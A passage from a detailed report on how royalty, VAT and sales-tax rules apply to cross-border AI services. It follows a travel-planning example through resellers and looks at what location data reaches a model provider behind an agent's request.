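The reply is weaker for a reseller that hosts the model. It holds the weights, must keep them confidential, and could not reproduce them without enormous expense. Plowgian and colleagues acknowledge that a tax authority might call the weights a secret formula or know-how. They counter that the reseller can run the weights but cannot learn a method or technique from billions of numbers.

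A reseller that learns nothing about the model has received little information about anyone's experience, which weakens the claim that it is paying for know-how. But Article 12 also covers payments for the use of a secret formula or process, and a company can use a process without understanding it. If the weights count as a formula at all, the reseller's ignorance may not defeat the claim that it is paying to use one.

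Fine-tuning also increases the risk that a payment will be treated as being for a right. A tax authority could compare it to making a derivative work, or to applying the model owner's scientific experience to a new problem. Taxpayers could answer that fine-tuning only runs existing software on new data.

### The United Nations articles

Countries that mostly import services have a reason to seek a taxing right that does not depend on classifying the payment as a royalty. The United Nations model treaty provides several such rights. Article 12A, added in 2017, lets the payer's country tax fees for managerial, technical or consultancy services even if the seller has no office there.

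*AI Prompt Engineering and the U.N. Model Treaty* (de Lima Carvalho, de Campos Martins and Bez-Batti, 2024) reports that the UN's commentary does not count routine access to a company's database as a technical service. The company used expertise to build the database but does not apply it for the particular client. Customising a database for one client does count. Ordinary inference resembles routine access, while a model that a seller fine-tunes on the customer's own records looks more like the customised database.

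It's less clear whether an automated service can be technical. De Lima Carvalho and colleagues argue that a technical service depends on a human provider applying their own expertise. They cite a 2008 decision on Indian domestic law, in which the Delhi High Court noted that technical services appear beside managerial and consultancy services, both of which rely on people. On that view, an agent that plans a trip without human help would fall outside Article 12A. Brazil's 2014 rules are broader and include services from "automated structures with clear technological content", so the same agent could be providing a technical service to a Brazilian customer.

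Article 12B, from 2021, avoids this difficulty by covering automated digital services directly. It lets the payer's country tax without a permanent establishment, but de Lima Carvalho and colleagues found in 2024 that few treaties had included it. Hebous and colleagues describe Article 12AA as covering cross-border service fees more generally. Two countries that adopted it would have less reason to argue about whether inference is a technical service, because fees for ordinary services could be taxable too. They would still have to distinguish service fees from royalties if Article 12AA and the royalty article set different rates or conditions.

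### Disputes in India and Australia

The 1989 treaty between India and the United States has a narrower test than Article 12A. As de Lima Carvalho and colleagues explain, the treaty covers technical fees if the service makes knowledge, skill or know-how available to the customer, or is ancillary to something for which the customer pays a royalty. Under an accompanying memorandum, technical input by the seller is not enough.

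If the orchestrator were in India instead of Ireland, its payment for ordinary inference would probably fail the first test, because the orchestrator would receive answers without gaining the skill to produce them. The second test matters when an Indian company hosts a model. If the company's payment for the weights were a royalty, the fees it paid for help installing and maintaining them could be taxable too.

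India's tax authorities have long tried to tax payments for software as royalties. In 2021, the Supreme Court of India held in Engineering Analysis Centre of Excellence v. Commissioner of Income Tax that payments by Indian users and distributors to foreign software suppliers were not royalties, because the contracts gave the buyers no right to exploit the copyright. The ruling helps an Indian reseller that passes on access to a foreign model. It gives less protection to one that hosts and fine-tunes the model, because that company may have acquired more than a copy for use or resale.

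Australia's tax office, by contrast, published a draft ruling in January 2024 under which some payments by software distributors would be royalties. Plowgian and colleagues, citing a June 2024 speech by deputy commissioner Rebecca Saint, report that the office has also said it is exploring withholding tax on transactions with cloud providers.

In August 2025 the High Court of Australia rejected, by four to three, the tax office's claim that an Australian bottler's payments for PepsiCo's drink concentrate included a hidden royalty for the brand. The case did not involve software, but it makes it harder to treat part of a product's price as a royalty when the contract charges only for the product. A cloud reseller could similarly argue that the price includes no royalty if its contract charges only for access, but not if the contract licenses the model weights.

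## How consumption taxes decide where the customer is

VAT applies to both royalties and service fees, so a seller that charges it can mostly ignore the dispute over which of these a payment for AI is. The seller does need to know whether the customer is a business and which country the customer is in. In the European Union, *Council Directive 2006/112/EC* (2006), usually called the VAT Directive, assigns each type of sale to a country, and *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) No 282/2011* (2011) lists the evidence that sellers may use to apply the directive.

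### Business customers and consumers

Under Article 44 of the directive, a service sold to a business is taxable in the country where the customer has its business. Under Article 45, a service sold to a consumer is generally taxable in the seller's country. Article 58 makes an exception for telecommunications, broadcasting and electronically supplied services, which are taxable where the consumer lives.

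Most AI services for consumers fall under that exception. The regulation defines an electronically supplied service as one that reaches the customer over a network, is essentially automated, involves minimal human intervention and would be impossible without information technology. Its examples include services that a computer generates automatically from data the customer enters. The Council adopted that wording in 2011, and it describes inference well.

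The amount of human intervention in a service can change which country gets the tax. Suppose the German app company has a travel expert rewrite every plan before the traveller in Lyon sees it. The sale then looks more like advice that a lawyer sends by email, which the regulation excludes. Under Article 45, Germany would collect 19 euros on the 100-euro plan, at its 19 percent rate, and France would collect nothing. The regulation doesn't specify how much human work is too much, so a company whose staff check one plan in twenty has to judge for itself.

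Sellers recognise business customers mainly by their VAT identification numbers, which they can check with the authorities. If a tour guide in Lyon gives a French VAT number and buys the same plan for work, the German company charges no VAT. The guide reports 20 euros of VAT to the French tax office and deducts the same amount in the same return. The German company still charges no VAT if the guide also uses the plan for a family holiday, unless the arrangement is abusive. If the guide gives no number, a seller of electronic services may treat the guide as a consumer, even if other information suggests a business.

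### Evidence of where a consumer lives

A seller rarely knows where its customers live, so the regulation lets it presume a location from certain records. The seller can presume that a customer lives where the telephone line is if the service arrives through a fixed line, or in the country whose code is on the SIM card if it arrives through a mobile network. In most other cases the seller needs two pieces of evidence that agree, which can include the billing address, the location of the device's IP address, bank details, the SIM card's country code and "other commercially relevant information". An EU seller with at most 100,000 euros a year of these sales needs only one piece, if it comes from someone other than the seller or the customer, such as a payment company.

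The traveller who uses the app over hotel Wi-Fi in Milan leaves an Italian IP address, a French billing address and French bank card details. The two French records agree, so the company can charge French VAT. (IP addresses are even weaker evidence when a program sends the request.) If the traveller had bought an Italian SIM card, and the plan counted as delivered through a mobile network, the presumption would be that the customer is in Italy. To overturn it, the company would need three pieces of evidence that agree, so it would have to find one more besides the French address and bank card.

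The same traveller could be treated as being in Italy for another purchase that evening. When a hotel sells electronic services in its own name together with a room, the regulation treats those services as supplied at the hotel. If the hotel in Milan includes an AI concierge in the price of the room, that service is taxable in Italy, while the plan from the German app is still taxable in France.

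Only the circumstances at the time of the sale count, so a move to Madrid a week later leaves the VAT in France.

### The VAT on the travel chain

The table shows how the rules apply to the chain of sales behind the 100-euro trip plan, using the standard VAT rates of France (20 percent), Germany (19 percent) and Ireland (23 percent).

| Sale | Price before tax (euros) | Where taxable | VAT reported (euros) | VAT deducted by the buyer (euros) | Tax kept (euros) |
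|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App company to traveller | 100 | France | 20.00 | 0 | 20.00 |
| Orchestrator to app company | 60 | Germany | 11.40 | 11.40 | 0 |
| Reseller to orchestrator | 40 | Ireland | 9.20 | 9.20 | 0 |
| Model company to reseller | 30 | United States | No VAT | No VAT | 0 |

The traveller pays 120 euros. The app company keeps 100 and owes France 20 in VAT, which it can report through its own tax office in Germany under an EU system called the One Stop Shop. The Irish and American sellers charge no VAT to their business customers in the EU. Instead, under the reverse charge, the German and Irish buyers each report the VAT on their purchase and deduct the same amount, because their own sales are taxable.

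France therefore receives 20 percent of what the traveller spent before tax, and the other countries receive nothing from these sales. France loses no tax even though the model company never learns that there is a traveller. The reseller only has to identify an Irish business, and the orchestrator a German one.

A mistake about the location of a company in the middle of the chain also has little effect on tax revenue. If the orchestrator turned out to be based in Luxembourg, where the rate is 17 percent, it would report 6.80 euros instead of 9.20 and deduct the same 6.80. Neither country would gain or lose. A mistake about the traveller's location has a much larger effect, because placing the traveller in Luxembourg would give that country 17 euros and deprive France of the 20 it is due.

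Companies in the middle of the chain do need tax numbers. According to *Tax for AI*, from the payment company Stripe, AI sellers must collect a business customer's tax ID to apply the reverse charge. If the orchestrator's agent opens an account with a bank card and no tax number, the reseller may treat the orchestrator as a consumer and add 9.20 euros of Irish VAT, which the orchestrator would then have to get corrected.

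### A bank that cannot deduct VAT

All of this depends on buyers being able to deduct the VAT on their purchases. Many countries exempt most banking services from VAT. An exempt bank charges no VAT on its loans, but it cannot deduct the VAT on what it buys to provide them. Hebous and colleagues list schools, public bodies and businesses too small to register as other buyers that cannot deduct VAT. If such buyers could get foreign AI untaxed, they would have a reason to buy it abroad instead of from a domestic seller that must charge VAT, so Hebous and colleagues want the reverse charge to cover them.

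The reverse charge gets the tax paid, but it doesn't determine which country should receive it. Suppose a bank has its head office in Luxembourg and branches in Germany, France, Spain and Sweden. It pays a US reseller 1 million euros for a year's access to an AI model that staff in all five countries use. The branches belong to the same company as the head office, and none of them can deduct any VAT.

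The table compares three ways of deciding where the purchase takes place. In the staff split, Luxembourg has 10 percent of the employees, Germany and France 30 percent each, Spain 20 percent and Sweden 10 percent. In the token split, half the tokens go to a team in Luxembourg that runs agents for the whole bank, while Germany and France get 15 percent each and Spain and Sweden 10 percent each. The table applies real VAT rates to fictitious shares.

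| Country (VAT rate) | All at head office (euros) | Split by staff (euros) | Split by tokens (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg (17%) | 170,000 | 17,000 | 85,000 |
| Germany (19%) | 0 | 57,000 | 28,500 |
| France (20%) | 0 | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| Spain (21%) | 0 | 42,000 | 21,000 |
| Sweden (25%) | 0 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Total | 170,000 | 201,000 | 189,500 |

The bank pays up to 31,000 euros more or less depending on the method, and France gets anything from nothing to 60,000.

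Under the EU regulation, the sale is taxed by default where the bank makes its essential management decisions, which here is Luxembourg. It is taxed in another country if the seller provides the service to a "fixed establishment" there, meaning an office that is reasonably permanent and has the people and equipment to receive and use the service for its own needs. The four branches would qualify. A rented server in a sixth country that runs the bank's agents probably would not, because it has no staff nearby. Moving agents between data centres should therefore not change which country charges the VAT.

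The seller has to work out which establishment receives the service. It first looks at the nature and use of the service, then, if those are not enough, at the contract, the order form, the VAT number and who pays. If it still cannot tell, or if one contract covers services used in an "unidentifiable and non-quantifiable manner", it may treat the whole sale as made to the head office. In the bank's case, 170,000 euros then goes to Luxembourg.

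That last rule suits legal advice or a consultant's report better than metered AI. If each branch has its own account with the reseller, the monthly bill may show exactly how many tokens each one used, and the reseller would struggle to argue that the use is non-quantifiable. If all five countries share one account, the rule fits. The bank can therefore influence the answer by how it sets up its accounts. The rule protects only the seller, because the regulation leaves the bank's own obligations unchanged.

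### The recharge method

The bank may know much more than its supplier about who uses the model. The OECD describes three ways to locate a purchase by a company with establishments in several countries. Tax authorities can look at which establishment uses the service, which one the seller delivers it to, or how the company divides the cost internally. The OECD expresses no preference, but it describes the last approach, the recharge method, in the most detail.

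Under the recharge method, the reseller sells to the head office that signed the contract and does not need to know about the branches. On a purchase of 1 million euros, the head office owes Luxembourg 170,000 euros of VAT under the reverse charge. It then charges each branch for its share, and the tax authorities treat these internal charges as sales. Under the staff split, the head office recharges 900,000 euros to the branches and deducts 153,000 euros of the VAT, leaving 17,000 euros for Luxembourg. The branches report VAT on their shares at local rates and cannot deduct it.

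An internal split needs an allocation key, and the OECD mentions the number of employees, office space and computer usage. Tokens are a form of computer usage, and a bank that pays by the token already has the count. But a token count only shows which account sent a request, and the Luxembourg team in the example sends requests for everyone. If tokens were the key, a bank could reduce its VAT by routing more of its agents through Luxembourg.

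The calculation includes only costs from outside suppliers. If the Luxembourg team's engineers earn 400,000 euros building agents on the model, the bank has to separate their salaries from the 1 million euros it paid the reseller. The OECD allows approximation where exact separation would be too burdensome.

The method is not standard in the EU, so the bank's legal form can matter more than who uses the model. While the guidelines were still a draft, International Tax Review's *OECD draft VAT guidelines may remove the need for an anti-abuse provision* reported that adopting them could make internal recharges subject to VAT for the first time under EU law. If the four branches were separate subsidiaries buying access from the Luxembourg company, each purchase would be an ordinary sale between businesses, taxable in the subsidiary's own country, and France would receive its share of the VAT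 without any special method.

### Use and enjoyment

Article 59a of *Council Directive 2006/112/EC*, the VAT Directive, also lets member states change where a service is taxed, but only by moving it into or out of the EU. A member state can treat a service as taxable outside the EU if its "effective use and enjoyment" takes place there. It can also tax a service that the ordinary rules place outside the EU if the service is used on its territory.

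If the bank had its head office in London, Article 44 could place the whole contract in Britain. A member state that had adopted the option could still tax the part that its local branch uses. This keeps that part from going untaxed if Britain does not tax it, but taxes it twice if Britain does. The option does not apply when the head office is in Luxembourg, because all five countries are in the EU.

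### Australia's draft ruling and Botswana's new rules

Australia taxes foreign sellers on services and digital products sold to an "Australian consumer". On 10 June 2026 its tax office published a draft ruling, GSTR 2026/D1, on how to identify such a consumer. According to the Australian Taxation Office's *Advice under development* (2026), the ruling was still not final in November. The draft adds detail on when a seller can accept that a customer is a registered business, but the tax commissioner's view has not changed, so the examples in the Australian Taxation Office's *Goods and Services Tax Ruling GSTR 2017/1* (2017) remain a good guide.

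An Australian consumer is an Australian resident for income tax purposes who either is not registered for GST, the Australian VAT, or is registered but buys nothing in the transaction for a business. The reference to income tax residence can give odd results. In one example, Steven, a retired senior public servant, lives in Britain and uses an online personal assistant. He is an Australian consumer because he belongs to a public sector pension fund, which makes him an Australian resident for tax. (Some services that people use abroad are free of GST under a separate rule, such as a haircut in Germany.)

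No seller could be expected to discover Steven's pension arrangements, so the law protects a seller that reasonably believes the customer is not an Australian consumer. Bloomberg Tax's *Australia Tax Agency Seeks Comments on Draft GST Ruling* (2026) notes that the draft ruling keeps two ways to reach that belief, through the seller's normal business systems or through reasonable steps to get more information. Sellers can also rely on evidence they collect under the rules of countries that the tax office considers comparable.

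In another example, Alex opens an account with a software company using an Australian home address and later pays with a German credit card. The tax office accepts that the company can treat Alex as living in Germany, because the card information dates from the time of the payment. An EU seller with only these two records would need a third, because the two contradict each other. In a further example, Mark redeems a gift voucher for software, and the seller collects no information about where Mark lives. The seller has not taken reasonable steps, so its belief about Mark's location is not protected. Prepaid AI credits that anyone can redeem with a code would raise the same problem.

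Botswana's test is closer to the EU's. The Parliament of Botswana's *Value Added Tax (Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025) treats a customer as resident if at least two of six factors point to Botswana, and these factors are the same kinds of evidence as in the EU list. If two point to Botswana and two to another country, the most reliable ones decide. Botswana might therefore treat a customer with a Botswanan billing address and bank account but a South African SIM card and IP address as either resident or non-resident, and a South African official could disagree.

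The Act covers "remote services", meaning services for which the seller's place of work has no necessary connection with the customer's location. These include a consultant's advice by video as well as a chatbot's answers. If the traveller lived in Gaborone, the German company would charge Botswana's VAT whether or not an expert rewrote the plan, so the EU test of human intervention would not matter.

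Botswana's rules are also stricter for the bank. Government entities and large businesses outside the VAT system must apply the reverse charge, so it covers buyers that cannot deduct VAT. Services that a company's foreign part provides to its Botswanan part count as purchases at fair market value, unless they would be exempt. This would cover the work of the bank's engineers in Luxembourg as well as the reseller's bill, which is more than the OECD's method covers.

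According to KPMG's *Botswana* (2026), Botswana repealed and re-enacted its VAT law, with amendments, from 1 July 2026. PwC reports that foreign sellers of remote services start charging the tax on 1 October 2026, and that the rate for services under the reverse charge is 14 percent.

### US sales tax on AI tokens and credits

The United States has no VAT. Most states instead charge a sales tax on the final purchase and usually exempt what a business buys to resell, so the reseller in the travel chain would normally pay no sales tax on its 30 euros of inference. A business that buys AI for its own operations gets no such exemption and cannot deduct the tax, so in a state that taxes the service it is in much the same position as the European bank.

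States disagree on whether AI is taxable. Kranz, Nebergall and Hague (2026), in *AI Tokens and Sales Tax*, advise sellers to start with what a token entitles the customer to receive, whatever the seller calls it. Depending on the state, access to a model could be classed as software as a service, remotely accessed software, data processing, an information service or something else. Where a seller meters prompts, computing and output separately, Kranz and colleagues recommend checking whether all three have the same tax treatment and the same location.

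Prepaid credits make the timing of the tax harder to settle. Suppose a customer buys 1,000 dollars of credits in January and spends them in March, partly on a chatbot and partly on renting computers to fine-tune a model. If the state taxes only one of these, the seller cannot know in January how much tax is due. Kranz and colleagues warn that such credits may not qualify as redemption codes under the Streamlined Sales and Use Tax Agreement, which harmonises the rules of a group of states.

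Washington State locates a service where the buyer first uses it. According to a National Law Review article on advertising, a seller that cannot apply the earlier steps in the state's list uses an address from its records, typically the billing address. For an AI service used in many places, a billing address in Seattle could therefore put the entire price in Washington. The US Constitution does not prevent this. In the presentation *Washington's Multiple Points of Use (MPU) Exemption*, Jennrich (2025), a senior state tax official, cites the Supreme Court's 1995 decision in Oklahoma Tax Commission v. Jefferson Lines for the rule that states need not apportion a sales tax. In that case, the Court let Oklahoma tax the full price of bus tickets for trips that ended in other states.

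Some states choose to tax only their share of the price. In Washington, a business that buys software or digital services for use inside and outside the state can pay a "use tax" on its Washington share instead of sales tax, according to the Sales Tax Institute's *Washington Clarifies Multiple Points of Use (MPU) Sales Tax Exemption*. Maryland, which began taxing data, information technology and software publishing services in July 2025, has a similar option. Under the Comptroller of Maryland's *Technical Bulletin No. 54* (2025), a buyer that expects to use a service in Maryland and elsewhere at the same time can give the seller a certificate and take over the duty to pay the tax.

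A company that buys $100,000 of AI access and expects a fifth of the use to be in Maryland would owe Maryland tax on $20,000. It may divide the use by any reasonable method that its records support. Without a certificate, it pays tax on the full $100,000 and can then claim a refund based on tax it paid elsewhere.

One weakness of the certificate for AI purchases is that the buyer must state Maryland's percentage at or before the sale, using the records it has then. One certificate can cover a subscription's renewals only while the percentage stays the same. A company whose agents use 5 million tokens one month and 500 million the next may not know the right percentage until the bill arrives. The recharge method avoids this problem because a bank can divide the cost after it has seen the usage.

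### The IMF staff's case for VAT

Hebous and colleagues, writing as IMF staff, call VAT the "most coherent and least distortionary" instrument they examined for taxing cross-border services, mainly because it taxes final consumption where customers are and treats foreign and domestic sellers alike. Businesses can deduct the VAT on their purchases, which keeps the tax from accumulating. VAT is also workable, since more than 60 countries already require foreign sellers of digital services or low-value goods to register and collect it, and several place that duty on the platform the sellers use.

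The travel example supports this, because the long chain, the user's uncertain location and the Norwegian data centre make no difference to the French revenue. The bank example fits the argument of Hebous and colleagues less well. They treat exempt buyers chiefly as a collection problem, which the reverse charge solves, but the reverse charge does not determine how five countries share the tax on one contract. The OECD leaves that choice to governments, which may pick incompatible methods. Finance and government are large users of software, so such cases are not rare.

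Hebous and colleagues estimate that a fully effective VAT on digital services could raise up to 12 percent of total tax revenue in advanced economies, 3.4 percent in emerging markets and 7.7 percent in low-income countries. The 12 percent figure is more than two-fifths of what VAT and sales taxes of every kind raise on average, which is about 28 percent of tax revenue. The estimates are upper bounds because they assume that every service that could be delivered digitally is, and they include financial and insurance services, which many VAT systems exempt. Hebous and colleagues acknowledge that much of the revenue would come from domestic services, some of which countries already tax. The estimates also don't separate AI from other digital services, so they are a poor guide to what a country would gain by taxing foreign models.

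In 2018, the US Supreme Court ruled in South Dakota v. Wayfair that states could require out-of-state sellers to collect sales tax. The immediate revenue gains were modest because many large online sellers were already collecting it.

VAT compares well with customs duties on digital imports. World Trade Organization members agreed in 1998 not to charge these duties, but the agreement lapsed at the end of March 2026. No country has introduced such a duty so far. Hebous and colleagues cite estimates that duties would raise 0.01 to 0.33 percent of government revenue, and argue that VAT on the same transactions could raise as much or more without penalising foreign sellers.

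A reduced VAT rate for AI might not make it much cheaper. Hebous and colleagues advise against special rates for digital products. In theoretical work they cite, a lower rate on digital newspapers raises the subscription price because the publisher relies more on readers and less on advertisers. A lower rate on e-books mostly increases the publisher's profit.

VAT cannot tax the profit of the company that owns the model. France collects 20 euros from the traveller's purchase whether the model company spends 10 euros or 35 to earn its 30. Sellers can bear part of a VAT, but the amount they bear does not depend on their profit. If the app company had to hold its total price at 100 euros, it would pay France 16.67 euros and keep 83.33, even in a year when it lost money.

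Sales to businesses leave the customer's country with even less tax. A French manufacturer that spends 1 million euros on a foreign model reports 200,000 euros of VAT and deducts all of it. France collects VAT later, when the manufacturer's customers buy its products, but the AI purchase adds none. The manufacturer also deducts the 1 million euros from its taxable profit in France, while the model company normally pays no French income tax on the sale if it has no office there.

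## What a provider can observe about the location behind an agent's request

France can collect its VAT on the trip without any help from the model company. Assigning the model company's 30 euros to France is harder, because someone has to know that the work was for a person who lives in Lyon. The app company knows this, but the model company is three sales away and has only the information that arrives with the request and its records on the account that sent it.

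### What arrives with a request

Businesses usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The customer opens an account, gives a billing address and a way to pay, and receives a secret key. Every request includes the key, so the seller knows which account to charge. In the travel example, that account belongs to the US cloud reseller.

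| Signal | What the model company sees | Whose location it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Billing address | United States | The reseller's |
| Payment country | United States | The reseller's bank's |
| IP address | A server the reseller uses | A machine's |
| End-user identifier | A scrambled code, or nothing | Nobody's |
| Processing region | Norway | The model's |
| Text of the request | A trip that starts in Lyon | Possibly the traveller's |

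The billing address and payment country are fairly good evidence of where the direct buyer is, but they stay the same when the reseller takes on customers in another country. The IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet, belongs to whichever server runs the program that sends the request. It would point to the traveller's phone if the traveller used the model company's own chatbot.

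The customer can sometimes choose the processing region. Anthropic's *Data residency* describes a setting that can keep inference in the United States for 10 percent more. The default lets it run in any available geography. A customer in Lyon can choose the US option, so the setting doesn't show where the customer is. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS distinguishes the region that receives a customer's call from the regions where the work may run, so a call sent to Virginia can be processed in Ohio or Oregon. These regions are the locations of computers, not of the customer.

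An end-user identifier can show a model company that two requests came from the same user, but not where that user lives. In *Safety best practices*, OpenAI encourages developers to send a "safety identifier", a string unique to each user, so that OpenAI can act against one abuser instead of the developer's whole business. The identifier is optional, and OpenAI asks developers to hash the username or email address first, which turns it into a code that does not reveal the original. Companies that pass requests on to many model providers take a similar approach. Vercel tells customers in *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* to use an opaque ID, and OpenRouter folds the ID into a hash and never forwards the raw version. In a long chain, the identifier may not even represent one person, since the orchestrator could send a single identifier for its own customer, the German app company.

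The remaining evidence is the text of the request. If a travel request mentions Lyon as the starting point, the customer may still live elsewhere, and a request in French could come from Brussels or Montreal. Reading customers' requests to guess where they live would also be a large intrusion on their privacy, and the evidence it produced would be weak.

### Where France drops out of the chain

The app company knows the traveller's country, France, from the billing address and card details it collected for VAT. Its server, which might be in Frankfurt, then sends the orchestrator a request for a five-day train trip from Lyon for under 800 euros. The orchestrator needs the dates and the budget but not the billing address, so the app company doesn't send it, and the orchestrator doesn't receive the traveller's billing country.

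Suppose the end user is in Lyon, but the orchestrator sees a German customer. The orchestrator splits the job into, say, twelve requests and sends them to the reseller from its own servers in Dublin, so the reseller sees an Irish customer. The reseller forwards the requests under its own account, so the model company sees an American customer. One of the twelve requests may only ask the model to turn a timetable into a table, with nothing in the text to indicate that the end user is in Lyon.

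Each company in the chain passes on what the next one needs to do the work. This doesn't include the traveller's country, so nobody has hidden it by leaving it out.

The model company can see even less if the cloud company runs the model. It then depends on the cloud company's reports for all its information about customers, and the cloud company knows only the Irish orchestrator.

### Location in agent standards

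Agents increasingly communicate through shared standards. The most common ones do not carry the end user's country from one company to the next, although such standards could.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for agents to reach tools and data. Its July 2026 version made every request self-contained, so a server may no longer rely on earlier messages to identify the caller. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), each request must include the protocol version and the capabilities of the calling program. The program's name is optional and unverified. The standard has no dedicated field for the end user or the user's country. In a sample request that Model Context Protocol (2026) published with the new version, a program named "my-app" searches for otters, and the request contains no information about the user.

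MCP's security rules also close off an indirect route. A user who logs in to a tool gives the calling program an access token, a digital pass unrelated to the tokens sellers use to meter text. If that tool then calls another service, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids it to hand over the same pass and requires a separate one. This limits the damage from a stolen pass, but the second service may not learn which user is behind the call. According to tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), developers' request for a standard way to act on a user's behalf was still open in May 2026, and companies connecting their own systems were improvising.

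Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for one agent to give work to another, reached version 1.0 in March 2026, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). Under A2A's rules, messages contain no information about the identity of the user or the calling program, so the receiving agent identifies its caller from the web connection. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that this caller may be a coordinator service working for an end user in another organisation. Each agent can also publish a card with its name, provider and skills. The Irish orchestrator could read a train-search agent's card to find out who sells the service, but the train-search agent gets no such card for the traveller.

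Payment records come closer to what a tax authority wants. Payment systems assume that a person clicks "buy", so the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to let merchants check that a user authorised an agent's purchase. A sample record from an early version, for a pair of shoes, has fields for a shipping address and the payer's name, but both are empty, and an itinerary needs no shipping address anyway. The record also covers only one purchase. It might show the German app company where the traveller is, but the company already knows that. When the reseller pays the model company, the payer is the reseller, not the traveller.

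MCP lets companies add their own fields, and OpenAI has done so. According to OpenAI's *Reference*, when ChatGPT calls an outside tool, it can send the user's city, region, country, time zone and coordinates, with anonymised codes for the user and the conversation. If the traveller had asked ChatGPT for a hotel during the stopover, the hotel company's tool might have learned that the user was in Milan. OpenAI calls the location a hint and warns developers that it may be missing. If the hotel tool then called another company's model, it would have to copy the country into its own request, which MCP does not require.

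A location field can also contain a guess. OpenAI's web search tool lets developers state roughly where a user is, to improve local results. In the forum thread *Models are told the user is in the USA*, a developer who had left the location out found that GPT-5.5 still received an instruction placing the user in the United States. Someone replied that this was expected behaviour and that the application was usually best placed to supply the location. The developer objected that the application didn't know it either. A separate OpenAI search tool supplies no location when the developer leaves the field out. This would serve an auditor better, because a blank is recognisable as missing data, whereas users might be logged as American only because developers skipped an optional setting.

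### How reliable an IP address is

An IP address is the only location signal a provider gets from a direct user without asking. Commercial databases use registration records and network measurements to match blocks of addresses to places. For an ordinary home connection, they are usually right about the country but much less reliable about the city. Most national taxes require only the country, but US state taxes would require a more precise location.

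Some location errors come from the way people connect. A virtual private network (VPN) sends traffic through a server elsewhere, and the provider sees that server's address. Company networks often do the same without the employee choosing it. Mobile operators usually route a roaming customer's data through the home network, so a phone on a French plan in Milan may appear to be in France on mobile data and in Italy on hotel Wi-Fi.

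Location errors matter most for small countries. Suppose a provider has 1 million requests from France and 10,000 from Luxembourg. If 1 percent of the French requests pass through a VPN server in Luxembourg, France's count falls by 1 percent and Luxembourg's doubles.

Better databases would not solve the problem for agents, because even a flawless one would place the orchestrator's twelve requests in the Dublin data centre they came from.

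### Published country figures for AI use

To estimate Claude use by country, Anthropic took a random sample of about 1 million conversations from early August 2025, classified them with a tool designed to preserve users' privacy, and inferred each conversation's country from the IP address, according to Axios' *Anthropic data shows uneven AI adoption* (2025). The United States accounted for 21.6 percent of use, and Anthropic ranked India second, followed by Brazil, Japan and South Korea. In a sample of similar size from November 2025, India's share was 5.8 percent, according to Anthropic's brief on the country.

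Anthropic also publishes an index that divides a country's share of use by its share of the world's working-age population. A country with 2 percent of the use and 1 percent of the working-age population scores 2. Researchers need that adjustment to compare how quickly countries are adopting AI, but a government dividing up revenue would want the unadjusted share.

Even the unadjusted share is rough for small countries. A country with 0.01 percent of the use would have about 100 conversations in a sample of 1 million, and chance alone could raise or lower that number by a fifth. A conversation that covers a week of programming also counts the same as one that asks about a recipe, although it uses far more tokens.

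The larger gap is that these country shares cover Claude.ai alone, the chatbot that people open themselves. Subscriptions, the part of the business closest to those figures, brought in only about 17 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. Anthropic (2026) added transcripts from its own API to its January report, but these leave out requests that other companies' platforms handle. In any case, an IP address for API traffic would mostly locate the customer's servers.

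The United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, or about 3 billion dollars, but only 21.6 percent of conversations. Dividing revenue by share of conversations would assign about 1 billion dollars to the United States and move 2 billion to other countries. Part of that difference may come from American companies that sell AI products to foreigners, which is the resale that a government would want to trace. Part may come from Americans paying more per conversation, or from free users elsewhere. The published figures can't separate these explanations.

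Other companies' statistics have similar gaps. OpenAI's 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT covered consumer plans but left out business accounts and the API. Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people in each country who use AI, using data from its own products and correcting for how common those products are. This measure counts people, so someone who asks one question a month counts as much as someone whose agents run all night.

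None of these methods would record the French traveller as a French user of the underlying model, because the requests reach the model company through an American account.

### Passing a country on without exposing the traveller

A law or contract could require each company that handles a request to pass on the end user's location. The privacy risk depends on how much they send. ChatGPT can send a tool coordinates and a code for the user, and a tool that stored both for a month might work out where someone lives and works. A consumption or revenue tax usually requires only the user's country.

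A two-letter country code on each request would reveal little about the user by itself, since "FR" fits nearly 70 million people. It can still identify someone when combined with other details. If a travel app has only three customers in Iceland, a code for Iceland next to a departure date and a hotel name may point to one of them. The code also reaches the model company only if every company in the chain passes it on. If three companies each do so for 90 percent of requests, the code arrives with about 73 percent of them.

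Companies could instead leave individual locations where they are and pass on totals. At the end of a month, the app company might report that 6,000 of its 10,000 plans went to customers in France, 3,000 to Germany and 1,000 to Spain. The orchestrator could merge this with reports from its other customers and send one summary to the reseller, which would do the same for the model company. No traveller's location would leave the app company. (Turning counts of plans into shares of an AI bill is a further step, since some plans take more work than others.)

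The drawback of totals is mainly commercial. They would show the supplier which markets the German company is growing in, and the supplier may sell to the company's competitors or start its own travel app. An independent auditor could collect the reports and release only the combined result, though somebody would have to pay for that.

Technical measures might reduce the need to trust an auditor. Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies to collect privacy-preserving data on token use so that governments can check what AI companies report. They also suggest research on confirming token counts with trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that can certify which program ran inside them. Both proposals are designed for counting tokens, so they would not show where the user is.

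The same hardware could in principle certify totals for each country. A program would read the app company's customer records, add them up and release only the sums, with proof that it had added correctly. The proof would not show that the records were accurate, so if the app company had recorded the traveller as Italian because of the hotel Wi-Fi, the certified total would include the mistake. The cloud company could not supply the records instead, because it has no list of travellers.

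## Sales through resellers: taxing the buyer or looking through to the end user

Only the German app company knows that the traveller lives in France. A tax on the model company's 30 euros can therefore either be based on the buyer that the model company knows or require someone to find out who used the result.

Direct-buyer sourcing assigns each sale to the country of the customer in the contract, so it puts the 30 euros in the United States because the cloud reseller is American. Look-through sourcing ignores the businesses in between and assigns every sale to the end user's country, which here is France.

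A seller can apply direct-buyer sourcing from its own records, but companies can change the result by changing which company is the buyer. If the cloud company signed its contract through a subsidiary in Singapore, the 30 euros would move to Singapore, even though the staff, computers and traveller stayed where they were. Look-through sourcing prevents this, but it needs information that the companies in the chain don't pass on.

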